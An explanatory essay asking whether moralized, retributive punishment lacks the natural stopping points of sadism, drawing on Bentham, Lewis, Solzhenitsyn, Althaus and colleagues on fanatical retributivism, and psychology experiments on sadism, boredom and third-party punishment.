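# Why moralized punishment may not satiate the way sadistic impulses do

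## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Sadists want someone to suffer because they enjoy it, while retributivists want it because the person has done wrong and, they believe, deserves it. Nearly every moral tradition condemns sadism, and most criminal courts give some weight to retribution. Since the eighteenth century, though, a handful of writers have suggested that people who hurt others from duty may do more harm than those with baser motives, because appetites are eventually satisfied and a sense of duty may not be.

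Suppose two guards work in a prison that still flogs its prisoners. The first likes hurting people. The second takes no pleasure in it, but he believes that the prisoners deserve their floggings and that somebody has to carry them out. On any one afternoon, prisoners may well have more to fear from the first guard, since he hits harder than the rules allow and picks his victims on a whim. But some evenings he would rather play cards, and most of his colleagues find him repellent. The second guard flogs everyone on his list. If the governor doubles the list, he stays late to finish it, his colleagues help, and he sleeps well afterwards. If the argument is right, making the prison ten times larger would hardly change the number of floggings the first guard carries out, while the second guard's number would grow with the prison.

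### Motives, and the ways they stop

*Sadism* means wanting others to suffer because their suffering gives pleasure. A schoolboy who hides a classmate's bag to enjoy her panic is being sadistic. Psychologists call the mild form found in the general population "everyday sadism". *Revenge* is retaliation for a wrong to oneself or one's own, as when a man scratches his neighbour's car because the neighbour poisoned his hedge. *Retribution* means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, whether or not it achieves anything else. Someone who lost nothing in a fraud, but still wants the fraudster in prison after learning that he is too ill to cheat anyone again, wants retribution.

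A person's *desert* is what they are owed because of what they have done, good or bad. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) describes retributivism as the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so that their suffering is good in itself. *Moralized punishment* is broader and includes any punishment that the punisher sees as right or required. Retribution is its main form, but it also includes a reformer's locking people up to improve them.

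A desire can stop in several ways. *Satiety* is the temporary fading of a desire after it has been satisfied. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch doesn't want another meal, but will by evening. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when a new bakery employee stops noticing the smell of bread. *Completion* is the end of a desire because its goal has been reached, as when someone pays the last instalment of a mortgage they wanted to pay off. A motive is *open-ended* if none of these stops it.

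Satiety is temporary, so the total harm depends on how soon the appetite returns. Habituation may end a habit, or it may lead a person to look for something stronger. Both act on feelings, so they might not affect a motive that doesn't aim at a feeling. Completion ends a motive when its goal is reached. It seems more likely to end a duty to punish than a desire for pleasure, because a prison sentence has a last day. Anyone who calls retribution open-ended therefore has to show that completion doesn't end it either.

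### The argument step by step

1. The pleasure of cruelty fades, through satiety or habituation, so a sadist pauses or stops.
2. Few people are sadists, so a sadist has trouble finding helpers.
3. A sadist must perceive the suffering in order to enjoy it. A retributivist needs only the fact that it occurs, and can leave the work to others.
4. Many people share the wish to see wrongdoers suffer.
5. Conscience does not restrain the retributivist, who believes the punishment to be right.
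6. Therefore moralized punishment can grow with the punisher's power, where sadism levels off.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Psychologists can test whether cruelty becomes less enjoyable with repetition and estimate how common each motive is in a population.

Premise 3 is mostly conceptual, because it follows from what the two motives aim at. If a sadist and a retributivist see a convincing film of a torture that never took place, the sadist has what he wanted as long as he believes it. The retributivist does not, since he wanted the man to suffer and the man is fine. If the suffering is real but neither of them ever hears of it, the retributivist's aim is met and the sadist gets nothing. The premise is weaker than it looks in one respect, because a sadist has to believe that someone is suffering but need not witness it. A monthly report covering a thousand victims might give him enough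 to gloat over. It is also an open factual question whether real retributivists are content with punishments they never witness, and the crowds at public executions suggest that many of them liked to watch.

Part of premise 5 is close to a truism, namely that a person who sincerely thinks an act is right will not feel guilty about intending it. The other part, whether pity, doubt or disgust stops him anyway, is an empirical question.

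The conclusion, step 6, also depends on a premise missing from the list, that retribution has no natural completion. The suffering a punisher inflicts is roughly the number of people he punishes multiplied by how much each of them suffers. More power increases that total only if he keeps finding more people guilty, or if he thinks each of them deserves more than he could inflict before. For example, a judge who wants each of a country's four hundred burglars to serve two years would inflict no more suffering if he had a million cells.

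### Bentham's three measures

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham approached the problem as a lawmaker would. He wrote *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, to introduce a penal code. In its twelfth chapter, he considers how much harm an act does when all its consequences are counted. The primary mischief falls on the victim, while the secondary mischief consists of the alarm other people feel and the danger that someone will do the same thing again. Motive affects this danger because a man who has once done harm from some motive may act on it again, and how likely that is depends on the motive's strength and constancy. To judge a motive across a whole population, Bentham adds a third measure, extensiveness, which is the number of people it moves.

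Before giving his rankings, he warns that the worst kind of motive is not the one that adds most to the danger.

| Motive | Strength | Constancy | Extensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (money, ease, survival, physical desire, fear of pain) | Among the most powerful | Among the most constant | Among the most widespread |
| Vengeance and other displeasure | Not settled | Much lower, except for "mere antipathy" | Not settled |
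| Religion | Often equal to vengeance, sometimes above every other motive | Much higher than vengeance | Below self-interest, though it can be universal in one state or district |

Bentham considers vengeance a less constant motive than the love of money because it depends on a quarrel. "No man is always in a rage," he writes in a footnote, whereas every man always loves money to some degree. Someone who has been violent in a quarrel may never have another as bad, and he quarrels with only a few people at once. A robber has a reason to rob wherever there are people with money. Bentham concludes that attacking a stranger during a robbery does more mischief to society than the same attack on an acquaintance out of vengeance.

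Religion moves fewer people to do harm than self-interest does, and it works irregularly, but it is far steadier than anger. A harmful act from religion is therefore worse than the same act from ill-will. The passage that later writers quote is in a footnote at this point, which is missing from editions that print only the body text. A man who decides to kill heretics, whether with his own hands or "with the sword of justice", will be as ready to do it at one time as at another. "Fanaticism never sleeps: it is never glutted". Philanthropy cannot stop it, because the fanatic counts trampling on philanthropy as a merit, and conscience cannot stop it, because fanaticism "has pressed conscience into its service". Greed, lust and vengeance are opposed by better motives such as piety, benevolence or honour, but no such motive opposes fanaticism.

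Bentham makes only part of the modern argument. His fanatic outlasts the avenger, but Bentham never compares the fanatic with a sadist, and by his own measures greed ranks above both. Two chapters later he says that society has most to fear from the excesses of the money motive, because of its "strength, constancy, and universality". His exception for antipathy also matters, because a settled hatred of some person or group may be as constant as fanaticism without any duty behind it.

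He also doubted that many people do harm purely from duty. In another note he says that most prosecutions come from ill-will or the hope of money, and that prosecuting from public spirit alone is rare because it takes a kind of heroism. He thought religious assassins were rare too, and that persecution was unusual in most of the Europe of his day. In certain countries, however, he believed it had paused only because there were no heretics to persecute. If he was right about those countries, people there stopped punishing because they ran out of victims, while still being disposed to punish.

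### A clear conscience

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis drew a similar contrast in the mid-twentieth century in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*. He suggested that people might be better off with robber barons as their rulers than with "omnipotent moral busybodies". The baron's cruelty may sometimes pause, and "his cupidity may at some point be satiated", but people who torment others for the victims' own good will do it without end, because they act "with the approval of their own conscience". Lewis gives no historical example of a baron whose cruelty paused or whose greed was satisfied, and he hedges the comparison with "may".

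Lewis was writing against reformers who held that punishment should only cure the offender or deter others. He wanted a return to desert, partly because desert limits how much a court may punish. Using the passage against retributivists therefore goes against his purpose, but it may still be fair. He argues that the torment is endless because the tormentor has a clear conscience, and an executioner who believes in desert has a clear conscience too. A retributivist can reply that he can punish with a clear conscience only up to the deserved amount. Lewis's reformer has no such limit and can only ask whether the cure has worked yet.

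Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had been a prisoner of the Soviet system, writes about actual tormentors in *The Gulag Archipelago*. In his chapter on the system's state security officers, he asks how such men can exist and complains that great literature gets them wrong. He says Shakespeare's evildoers know that their souls are black. Macbeth's excuses were feeble and his conscience devoured him, and even Iago was "a little lamb". Solzhenitsyn argues that their imagination and strength "stopped short at a dozen corpses" because they had no ideology. The passage also circulates in English with "villains" instead of "evildoers", and Mahoney (2017) quotes that version in *Judging Communism and All Its Works*.

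Solzhenitsyn argues that ideology lets a man think his acts are good and earns him praise and honours instead of curses. The Inquisitors had Christianity, the colonizers civilization, the Nazis race and the Jacobins equality. He attributes the twentieth century's evildoing on a scale of millions to ideology. His account includes both the quiet conscience (premise 4) and the supply of allies (premise 5). He also thinks that evildoing has a threshold. A man may waver between good and evil all his life and still turn back, until the extremity of his acts or "the absoluteness of his power" takes him across it. Solzhenitsyn compares this to the photoelectric effect, in which a weak bluish light knocks electrons out of lithium but no amount of yellow light will.

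Ideology, however, covers much more than the belief that people deserve punishment. To show what Shakespeare's evildoers could not do, Solzhenitsyn uses a rumour, which he does not vouch for, that between 1918 and 1920 the secret police in Petrograd and Odessa fed some condemned prisoners to the animals in the city zoos. The justification he imagines for them is thrift, and has little to do with what the prisoners deserved. These enemies were going to die anyway, and the zoos needed food.

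Some of the chapter's details complicate the argument. One official, Terekhov, still remembered the first man he had sentenced to death. "I was sorry for him," he said, but he forgot many of those who came after and stopped counting. Premise 1 treats habituation as something that weakens the wish to hurt, but in Terekhov it seems to have weakened pity, which was a restraint. Near the end, Solzhenitsyn himself demands moralized punishment. He wants every surviving perpetrator found and tried, but he rules out doing to them any of the things they did. He wants each to say aloud that he was an executioner and a murderer. If a quarter of a million people said it, he asks, "would it, perhaps, be enough?" He is not certain, but he is looking for a point at which the demand would be complete, even though few people had better cause for anger without limit.

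### Insatiable moral desires

The most explicit recent version of the argument comes from Althaus and colleagues. They write about ideological fanaticism, which they define by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They judge it a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attribute one of the two exceptions, King Leopold's Congo, mainly to greed. They also attribute 69 per cent of the deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These classifications are their own, and they say that they are not historians and remain unsure of many of them.

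They use his footnote as the epigraph to their discussion of "insatiable moral desires". They argue that most people are satisficers, who settle for good enough, compromise, and trade with others, while fanatics are more likely to maximize. Moral preferences in general also seem to them more *scope-sensitive* than selfish ones, meaning that people care about the outcome more nearly in proportion to its amount. They connect this with the researcher Carl Shulman's point that moral preferences take a lot of resources to satisfy. An egoist would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, regards every unused galaxy as a waste. They write that for a fanatic there is perhaps "no punishment severe enough".

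They describe ordinary retributive attitudes as having two limits. Most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and most do not endorse extreme or permanent suffering. They use the term *fanatical retributivism* for an outlook without those limits, the wish to inflict extreme or endless suffering on a broad class of people whom the fanatic considers evil. The limits correspond to the two factors in the multiplication, how many people suffer and how much each one suffers. They came to see the worry as less far-fetched than they had first thought after a minority of respondents in their six-country survey endorsed eternal torment.

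So their claim is narrower than the slogan that duty never tires. On their account, ordinary retribution has a stopping point, which fanaticism could remove. Scope sensitivity is part of moral concern in general, including the wish to relieve suffering, and they say it is not a fault. Whether punishment has a stopping point depends on the form of the punisher's goal. Someone who wants each guilty person to get what he deserves has a goal with a finite total, while someone who wants as much deserved suffering as possible has no such limit and would have a reason to welcome more guilt. The second goal can look like a natural extension of the first if the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, but most retributivists would be appalled by it.

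Their historical evidence for a retributive motive is indirect. Torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng served to deter, to extract information and to keep control. They infer that retribution was also a motive because the suffering often seemed more intense and extensive than those purposes required. But sadists on the staff would also have caused excess suffering, and the researchers accept that ideology can let people act on sadistic wishes while still thinking well of themselves.

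They also update the delegation step, the second half of premise 3, by suggesting that a sufficiently powerful AI might make carrying out a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. Killing once required direct physical involvement, and the crew of the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, could probably not have killed the city's civilians by hand. A retributivist who wants only that the suffering occur would lose nothing by being distant from the act. He would also not have to see the suffering, and revulsion at the sight may restrain some punishers who have clear consciences.

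## Does the pleasure of cruelty wear out?

The argument's first premise is that a sadist eventually has enough of cruelty, like the guard who would rather play cards some evenings. But an appetite can wear out in three ways, which lead to very different amounts of suffering.

The guard might stop for good because flogging has become as dull to him as any other job. He might stop for a few days and then start again. Or ordinary floggings might no longer excite him, so he looks for a heavier whip or a prisoner he hasn't hurt before. Needing a larger dose to get the same effect is called *tolerance*, and heavy drinkers develop it too. Novelty can also revive an appetite without a larger dose, which is why people who can't finish their pasta still have room for cake.

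The argument holds even if the guard only pauses between floggings, as long as he wants no more of them in a large prison than in a small one. It is weaker if he needs a new victim or a harsher method each time, because a larger prison can supply more of both.

### How repetition changes a feeling

In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), the psychologist Richard Solomon tried to explain why people come to crave things they once did without, and sometimes things they once dreaded. In his account, a strong stimulus first produces a reaction, State A, which peaks within seconds and then sinks to a steady level while the stimulus continues. When the stimulus ends, the feeling swings past normal into an opposite one, State B, which peaks quickly and fades slowly.

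He tried this on sleeping newborns, about twelve hours old and probably not hungry. He put a bottle in their mouths, let them suck for a minute and took it away. They were crying within ten seconds and went on for several minutes. They would not have cried if he had left them alone, so a minute of pleasure had made them want something they hadn't wanted before.

Repetition weakens State A and makes State B stronger and longer-lasting. When Solomon and his colleagues gave dogs a ten-second shock to the hind feet, the dogs' heart rates rose sharply during the shock and fell below normal after it. In dogs that had already received hundreds of shocks over many days, heart rates barely rose during the shock, then fell much further than in new dogs and took a long time to recover.

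The first reaction can be pleasant or unpleasant. The first few doses of an opiate bring a rush of pleasure and then a mild craving. After many doses, the drug brings only contentment, and going without it brings agony. The agony would fade if users waited, but they take another dose because that ends it fastest. With parachuting, the first reaction is unpleasant. Soldiers may yell with terror during their first free fall, and a few minutes after landing they are chatting and elated. If the terror shrinks with practice while the elation grows, they can end up loving something that used to frighten them.

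Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, suggest that sadism develops through an opponent process. According to the course notes *The root causes of evil*, their version is that the first reaction weakens over time and the opposite one comes to dominate. Most people feel distress when they hurt someone innocent, so their opposite reaction would be relief or even elation. For someone who enjoys it from the start, the pleasure would fade and an unpleasant reaction would come to dominate, as happens with opiates.

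| Reaction to hurting someone at first | First few times | After many times | Reason to do it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Strong distress, then slight relief | Slight distress, then strong relief | To get the relief |
| Pleasure | Strong pleasure, then a slight low | Slight pleasure, then a deep low | To end the low |

The person doesn't lose interest in either case. Someone who starts out distressed finds cruelty more enjoyable with practice, and the distress that held him back fades, much as the Soviet official Terekhov pitied the first man he condemned but forgot many of the others. Someone who starts out enjoying cruelty does find that the pleasure fades, as premise 1 predicts, but this doesn't make him stop, just as heroin addicts don't give up heroin when the rush goes.

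The theory also suggests why either of them might escalate. The dogs' hearts slowed more after stronger shocks than after weaker ones, so a worse act might bring more relief. A person whose pleasure has faded might need a worse act to feel any. But these effects depend on frequent repetition, and the after-reaction dies away if nothing renews it, so a sadist who rarely gets the chance to hurt anyone might never develop the craving.

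This is weak evidence. Solomon describes his own opening claims as "very dogmatic" and the experiment with newborns as brief and incomplete, and he has to assume that a dog's heart rate reflects its feelings. The heart rates of the people giving the shocks would also have been more relevant to whether the pleasure of cruelty wears out.

People can learn to enjoy things that are unpleasant at first. Rozin, Guillot and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, found 29 such activities that substantial numbers of people enjoyed, including ones involving sadness, fear, exhaustion, pain and disgust. However, these people enjoyed their own discomfort, which is very different from enjoying someone else's.

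The people who enjoy cruelty most also seem to be those who feel least for the victim, which is hard to square with the idea that sadists start out distressed. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, review two experiments in which participants believed they were grinding up insects. Those who scored high on coldheartedness, a component of psychopathy, enjoyed it more. The review *Psychopathy and Sadism* suggests another explanation: people who react weakly to others' fear can more easily learn to take pleasure in causing harm. If they never felt much distress, relief from it can explain little of their pleasure. But an experimenter who tests a cold person only once can't tell whether he was always like that or has become used to cruelty, as the dog became used to the shocks after hundreds of them.

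### Insects, noise and hot sauce

Researchers can't let people hurt one another over long periods, so they use short sessions and fake victims. An experiment by Martens and colleagues comes closest to testing repetition. As Lobbestael and colleagues describe it, the experimenters told participants to begin by grinding up either one bug or five in a simulated killing task. Mood changed more favourably in those told to kill five. If people had quickly become sated, the opposite should have happened. But five is a small number, and the people told to kill more bugs may have had more need to feel all right about what they had done.

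In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) used a similar procedure to see who would choose to kill. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter to kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. Three live pill bugs sat next to it in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, names meant to make them more endearing. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

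Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and the same number chose to help. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in students' scores on a sadism questionnaire, when the researchers held other dark personality traits, gender and fear of bugs constant. When they left out gender and fear of bugs, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Among students with high sadism scores, the killers reported much more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen another job. Among students with low scores, killing made no difference to pleasure.

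The students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure, but this is weak evidence against satiety because nobody could kill more than three, and the students rated their pleasure only once, at the end. Those who were enjoying themselves also had more reason to carry on, so the students who killed all three might have enjoyed the session most even if everybody found the third bug less fun than the first.

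Sadistic students also tended to report slightly less pleasure than others whichever job they chose, though this could easily be chance. Buckels and colleagues suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for generally low positive emotion. If so, a sadist would probably pause while the lift in mood lasts and start again when it's gone.

Their second experiment, also with 71 students, was a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, at a strength from 0 to 10. The opponent always chose 0, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. More sadistic students gave stronger blasts. Once they had seen that the opponent wouldn't fight back, they also gave stronger blasts than their first one would have predicted. The game had only eight rounds, of which the students won six, but the more sadistic students showed no sign of losing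 interest in that time.

Some of the students had to work for each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text. Students with higher sadism scores did this more often. Buckels and colleagues conclude that, of the dark personalities they studied, only sadists will put in effort to hurt an innocent person. The evidence is weak, because the link was only marginally significant once they controlled for the other traits (p = .08). *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* offers some support, but its task didn't involve hurting anyone. People were offered points to approach unpleasant images, and those who scored higher on everyday sadism needed fewer points, even after controlling for the other dark traits.

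Buckels and colleagues come close to rejecting premise 1. They write of sadism's "self-sustaining quality", which they think may make it more dangerous than antisocial behaviour that depends on outside rewards. Their experiments suggest that sadists find cruelty rewarding in itself, but they don't show that it stays rewarding, since people can enjoy something at first and then tire of it.

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, looked at how people's mood changes after aggression. They ran eight studies with 2,255 people. In several, participants chose the volume and length of a noise to play into someone's headphones. In another, they chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. More sadistic participants were more aggressive and enjoyed it more at the time, but afterwards their mood got worse, and they reported more sadness and anger.

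In one of the studies, the researchers told half the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. Sadists enjoyed the aggression more than other people did only if they believed it had caused a migraine. If they thought the noise had done no real harm, they enjoyed the aggression less than non-sadists did. They never saw the victim's migraine, so it seems that a sadist can enjoy suffering he has only been told about, at least when he thinks he caused it.

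Opponent-process theory predicts that someone who enjoys cruelty from the start will feel pleasure followed by a low. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares this low to a hangover. Some drinkers treat a hangover with another drink, and he thinks sadists "might respond to the post-aggression doldrums by seeking another victim".

This is a conjecture, and the low mood might instead discourage sadists from being cruel again, just as someone who feels ill after eating a whole box of chocolates may decide not to buy another. If so, cruelty does limit itself, though for a different reason from the one in premise 1. The theory also predicts that the low gets deeper with each repetition, which can't be tested by looking only at how people feel after a single session.

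Other studies have more mixed results. *The flux, pulse, and spin of aggression-related affect* (2021) analyses the moods of 2,173 people before, during and after they hurt someone in a laboratory or online task. Among less aggressive people, positive feelings dipped during the act and recovered afterwards. Among more aggressive people, they stayed fairly level throughout, which the researchers had not predicted. Perhaps some people are aggressive partly because hurting someone doesn't put them off, rather than because it gives them a great thrill. These findings are compatible with the hangover, because the study was about aggressive people in general, and someone's positive feelings can hold steady while he also gets sadder and angrier.

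Violent video games seem to leave sadists feeling better. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, players with higher sadism scores reported less negative mood after a violent game, but there was no such link after a non-violent one. Such a game might quiet a sadist's urge to be cruel for a while without hurting a real person, or the players may just have enjoyed doing something they like.

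### Boredom as a cause of cruelty

In the argument, the prisoners are saved because the guard gets bored of flogging and does something else. But boredom can also make people cruel. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports surveys of 1,780 people in which those who were often bored in everyday life also scored higher on sadism. Surveys of another 1,740 people showed the same link in particular settings, including internet trolling, the military and parenting. For example, parents who felt bored while looking after their children were more likely to report having enjoyed hurting them or making jokes at their expense.

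A follow-up in schools gave a similar result. Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2023), in *I enjoy hurting my classmates*, report a correlation of .36 between being bored at school and sadistic actions there, so boredom could account for about 13 per cent of the variation in sadism. The 1,038 students were between 10 and 18 years old. The study used reports from classmates as well as from the students themselves, which helps because few children admit to bullying. But surveys like these can't show whether boredom leads to sadism or the reverse, since a child who enjoys hurting others may find lessons duller than most children do.

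The experiments are better evidence, and involved 4,097 people. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes one in which 129 participants handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle for twenty minutes. Some watched a film of a waterfall, chosen to bore them, and others watched a documentary about the Alps. Each cubicle also contained three maggots in named cups and another harmless coffee grinder, and the researchers told participants they could shred the maggots if they wished. Thirteen people did, and twelve of them were watching the waterfall. If the two groups were the same size and boredom made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 300 experiments.

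In later online studies, bored participants could change the payment they thought another participant would get. When they could either add or take away money, boredom increased taking only among people who scored high on sadism. When they could not add money, boredom made even people with the lowest sadism scores take more. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a desire for excitement and novelty helped explain the effect.

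This complicates the example of the guard and his cards. Having something else to do kept bored participants who weren't sadistic from being cruel, but it didn't stop the sadists. A pack of cards might therefore do little to protect prisoners from a guard who likes hurting people, even if it might protect them from an ordinary bored one.

The participants were bored of a waterfall, though, rather than cruelty, and none of these experiments shows that someone who tires of one way of hurting people moves on to another. That would be a natural guess, since a person who wants novelty will find an unfamiliar cruelty more attractive than a familiar one, but he might equally turn to something harmless.

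It's also unclear how much of this behaviour is sadism. Baumeister and Campbell treat thrill-seeking as a separate source of violence, and point out that people who hurt others to escape boredom often don't intend the harm. Somebody who grinds up a maggot after watching a waterfall for fifteen minutes may just want something to happen. Young's account mentions a link between grinding and feeling pleasure or satisfaction, but that could be pleasure in the noise. In the last study, boredom increased retaliation too, so it may not clearly favour either side of the comparison between sadists and punishers.

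### Following sadists over time

The studies described here measured who is cruel, who enjoys it and how people feel soon afterwards, but none directly measured whether sadists become sated. To measure that, researchers would have to let the same people be cruel repeatedly and record whether each act gave them less pleasure than the one before and whether they came to want to stop.

Questionnaires touch on the subject only in passing. One sadism scale that Lobbestael and colleagues describe includes the statement "I never get tired of pushing people around". A person who agrees with it may be describing himself accurately or boasting. Lobbestael and colleagues also warn that people who score high on these scales don't always behave sadistically when they get the chance.

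One study followed people over time. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2017) found that repeated exposure to violent video games predicted later everyday sadism, according to Buhler's *Understanding Sadism* (2025). If that relationship is causal, playing violent games makes people more sadistic. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pleasure of cruelty wears out, though it's compatible with players feeling better straight after a game. But playing a game isn't the same as hurting a person, and a trait score doesn't measure whether a player enjoys the hundredth killing as much as the first.

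In the most extreme cases, sadists seem to escalate. Buhler mentions criminals of the last hundred years or so who kept thinking of new and elaborate ways to torture people. Such cases show that some sadists don't stop on their own, and that novelty can matter a great deal to them. They don't show how common this is, because someone who hurts one person, gets nothing from it and never does it again doesn't become notorious.

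Harm can also continue after the pleasure ends. In another bug-grinding experiment, by Lobbestael and colleagues, participants killed more bugs after the researchers had given them a negative attitude to bugs than after they had given them a positive one, but they didn't enjoy the killing more. If people can kill more without enjoying it more, they might also keep killing when they enjoy it less, out of habit or because colleagues expect it, as a guard might keep flogging after he stops enjoying it.

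These researchers could easily design a better experiment with the tools they already have. They could let people blast an imaginary opponent with noise for as long as they liked, and ask them to rate their pleasure after every blast. When a participant had had enough, the researchers could offer him the same opponent again, a new opponent or a louder noise, then repeat the offers a week later. A participant who refused everything both times would have stopped. If he refused on the day but started again a week later, he would only have paused, and the argument could still hold. It would be more worrying if his pleasure returned as soon as he had a new opponent, because a sadist with a whole country in his power would never run out of new victims.

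## How common are sadism and the wish to see wrongdoers suffer?

Even a sadist who never tired of cruelty would need helpers, or at least people who didn't stop him, to hurt people across a whole country. Under the argument's assumptions, he would struggle to find them because few people share his tastes, while someone who punishes wrongdoers would have plenty of allies. In the prison, this difference depends on how many of the other guards resemble the first guard and how many resemble the second.

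Researchers have tried to count both sadists and people who want wrongdoers to suffer, but with very different thresholds. In an economic game, they may count someone as a punisher because he gave up a tenth of a day's wage to fine a stranger, while a psychiatrist counts someone as a psychopath only if he meets a long list of criteria. Researchers who set a much lower threshold for punishers than for sadists will find far more punishers, regardless of how common each group really is.

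### Counting sadists

Psychologists usually measure sadism with questionnaires. The one that Buckels and colleagues gave their students before the bug-killing experiment has ten statements, such as "Hurting people is exciting". The scores show who is more sadistic than whom, but no particular score marks the point where sadism begins, so they don't show how many people are sadists.

These experiments can't show that everyday sadism is "more common than we might think", although the Association for Psychological Science presented them as evidence of this in *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*. The students in the bug-killing experiment were 20 years old on average, nearly three-quarters of them were women, and those who chose to kill bugs were also avoiding other unpleasant jobs.

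Moving the cut-off for a diagnosis can change its estimated prevalence several-fold. *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on cruel and callous personalities, gives an example from narcissism. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 per cent had narcissistic personality disorder when only one of their symptoms had to cause trouble in their social life or at work. The figure fell to 1 per cent when every symptom had to cause distress or impairment.

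Estimates of psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, vary in the same way. An analysis of 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults put it at 4.5 per cent of the general population. With one widely used checklist, which critics say relies too heavily on criminal behaviour, the figure was 1.2 per cent.

Sadism has no comparable clinical figure, not even a disputed one. American psychiatrists proposed a diagnosis of sadistic personality disorder in 1987 but dropped it from their manual in 1994, so no official criterion separates sadists from everyone else. Psychopathy is a poor substitute because psychopaths may not care whether their victims suffer, whereas sadists want them to suffer.

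The largest survey on a question close to this one covered more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them, though only 6.4 per cent agreed strongly. *What is malevolence?* notes that perhaps 4 per cent of people may answer insincerely, but that more people would probably hide such a wish than invent one.

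This statement is a doubtful measure of sadism, though. It doesn't mention pleasure or say that the victims are innocent. A father might agree with it while thinking of the man who murdered his daughter. The part about hell makes this reading more likely, because few people would accept damnation for pleasure, but someone consumed by hatred might. So some of the 17 per cent are probably avengers or retributivists, and some sadists will have said no.

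Other statements have the opposite problem. About 12 per cent of the same people disagreed that hurting others would make them very uncomfortable. They may lack an inhibition that most people have, but people can be comfortable with causing harm without enjoying it, as is presumably true of many slaughterhouse workers.

A stricter test would require a pattern across many questions. More than two million people have taken this questionnaire or a longer version of it on a website, and about 3 per cent of them score at least as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. The questionnaire covers selfishness and manipulation as well as cruelty, and people who look up a test of their own dark side aren't a random sample. The figures still give a rough range, from about one person in thirty with a consistently dark personality to about one in six who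 would like to make somebody suffer.

People who commit atrocities might include a larger share of sadists than the general population does. In *Evil*, Baumeister looked at experiments and at accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers, and concluded that brutality against innocent people for pleasure is largely a myth. He thinks most perpetrators don't enjoy what they do, at least at first. The US Justice Department's library of crime research lists the book's four root causes of evil as material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure.

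The words "at least at first" set another cut-off, because whether a perpetrator counts as someone who enjoys harming people depends on when he is asked. Solomon's parachutists were terrified at first and elated later, and a torturer who vomits after his first session may come to look forward to later ones. He also has good reason to lie about enjoying it, since a court will probably be harder on a man who enjoyed torturing people than on one who says he hated it. Baumeister's conclusion that most perpetrators aren't sadists is plausible, but their own accounts probably understate how many came to enjoy harming people.

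### Paying to punish a stranger

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported on games played by 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. The players included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, villagers in Fiji and residents of Missouri.

One of the games tested third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the offence did not harm. The first player received a day's local wages and chose how much to share with the second. A third player, who had half a day's wages, could spend a fifth of his money to deduct three times that amount from the first player. For example, if the first player received $100 and kept it all, punishing him left him with $70 instead of $100 and the third player with $40 instead of $50.

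The players were anonymous and played only once, so the third player had nothing to gain by punishing. Two-thirds of the people in that role still paid to punish someone who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished more often as the offers got smaller.

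Some people in every population therefore seem to punish strangers, but they are not always a majority. Differences between populations accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how readily people punished. Adding each person's sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised this only to 41 per cent. Where someone lives seems to matter much more than their wealth or education.

Other research supports this. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. *A universal human psychological response* (2020), from ASU News, describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The study found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and in how social norms influence it.

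The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby warned against reading too much into anonymous games. According to The Psychologist, he argued that our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew one another, so they would rarely have punished anyone anonymously. People might therefore bring habits into the game that make sense only when others are watching. This is a serious objection to some theories of how punishment evolved, but it matters less for counting potential helpers, because a regime that wants people to denounce their neighbours can use them whatever their motives.

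Henrich and colleagues also had people play a game in which one player decided how much to give to another, who couldn't object. Populations that punished more also gave more. This is a link between averages, so it doesn't show that the individuals who punished were the generous ones. But it fits the argument that someone who punishes can recruit decent people as well as cruel ones.

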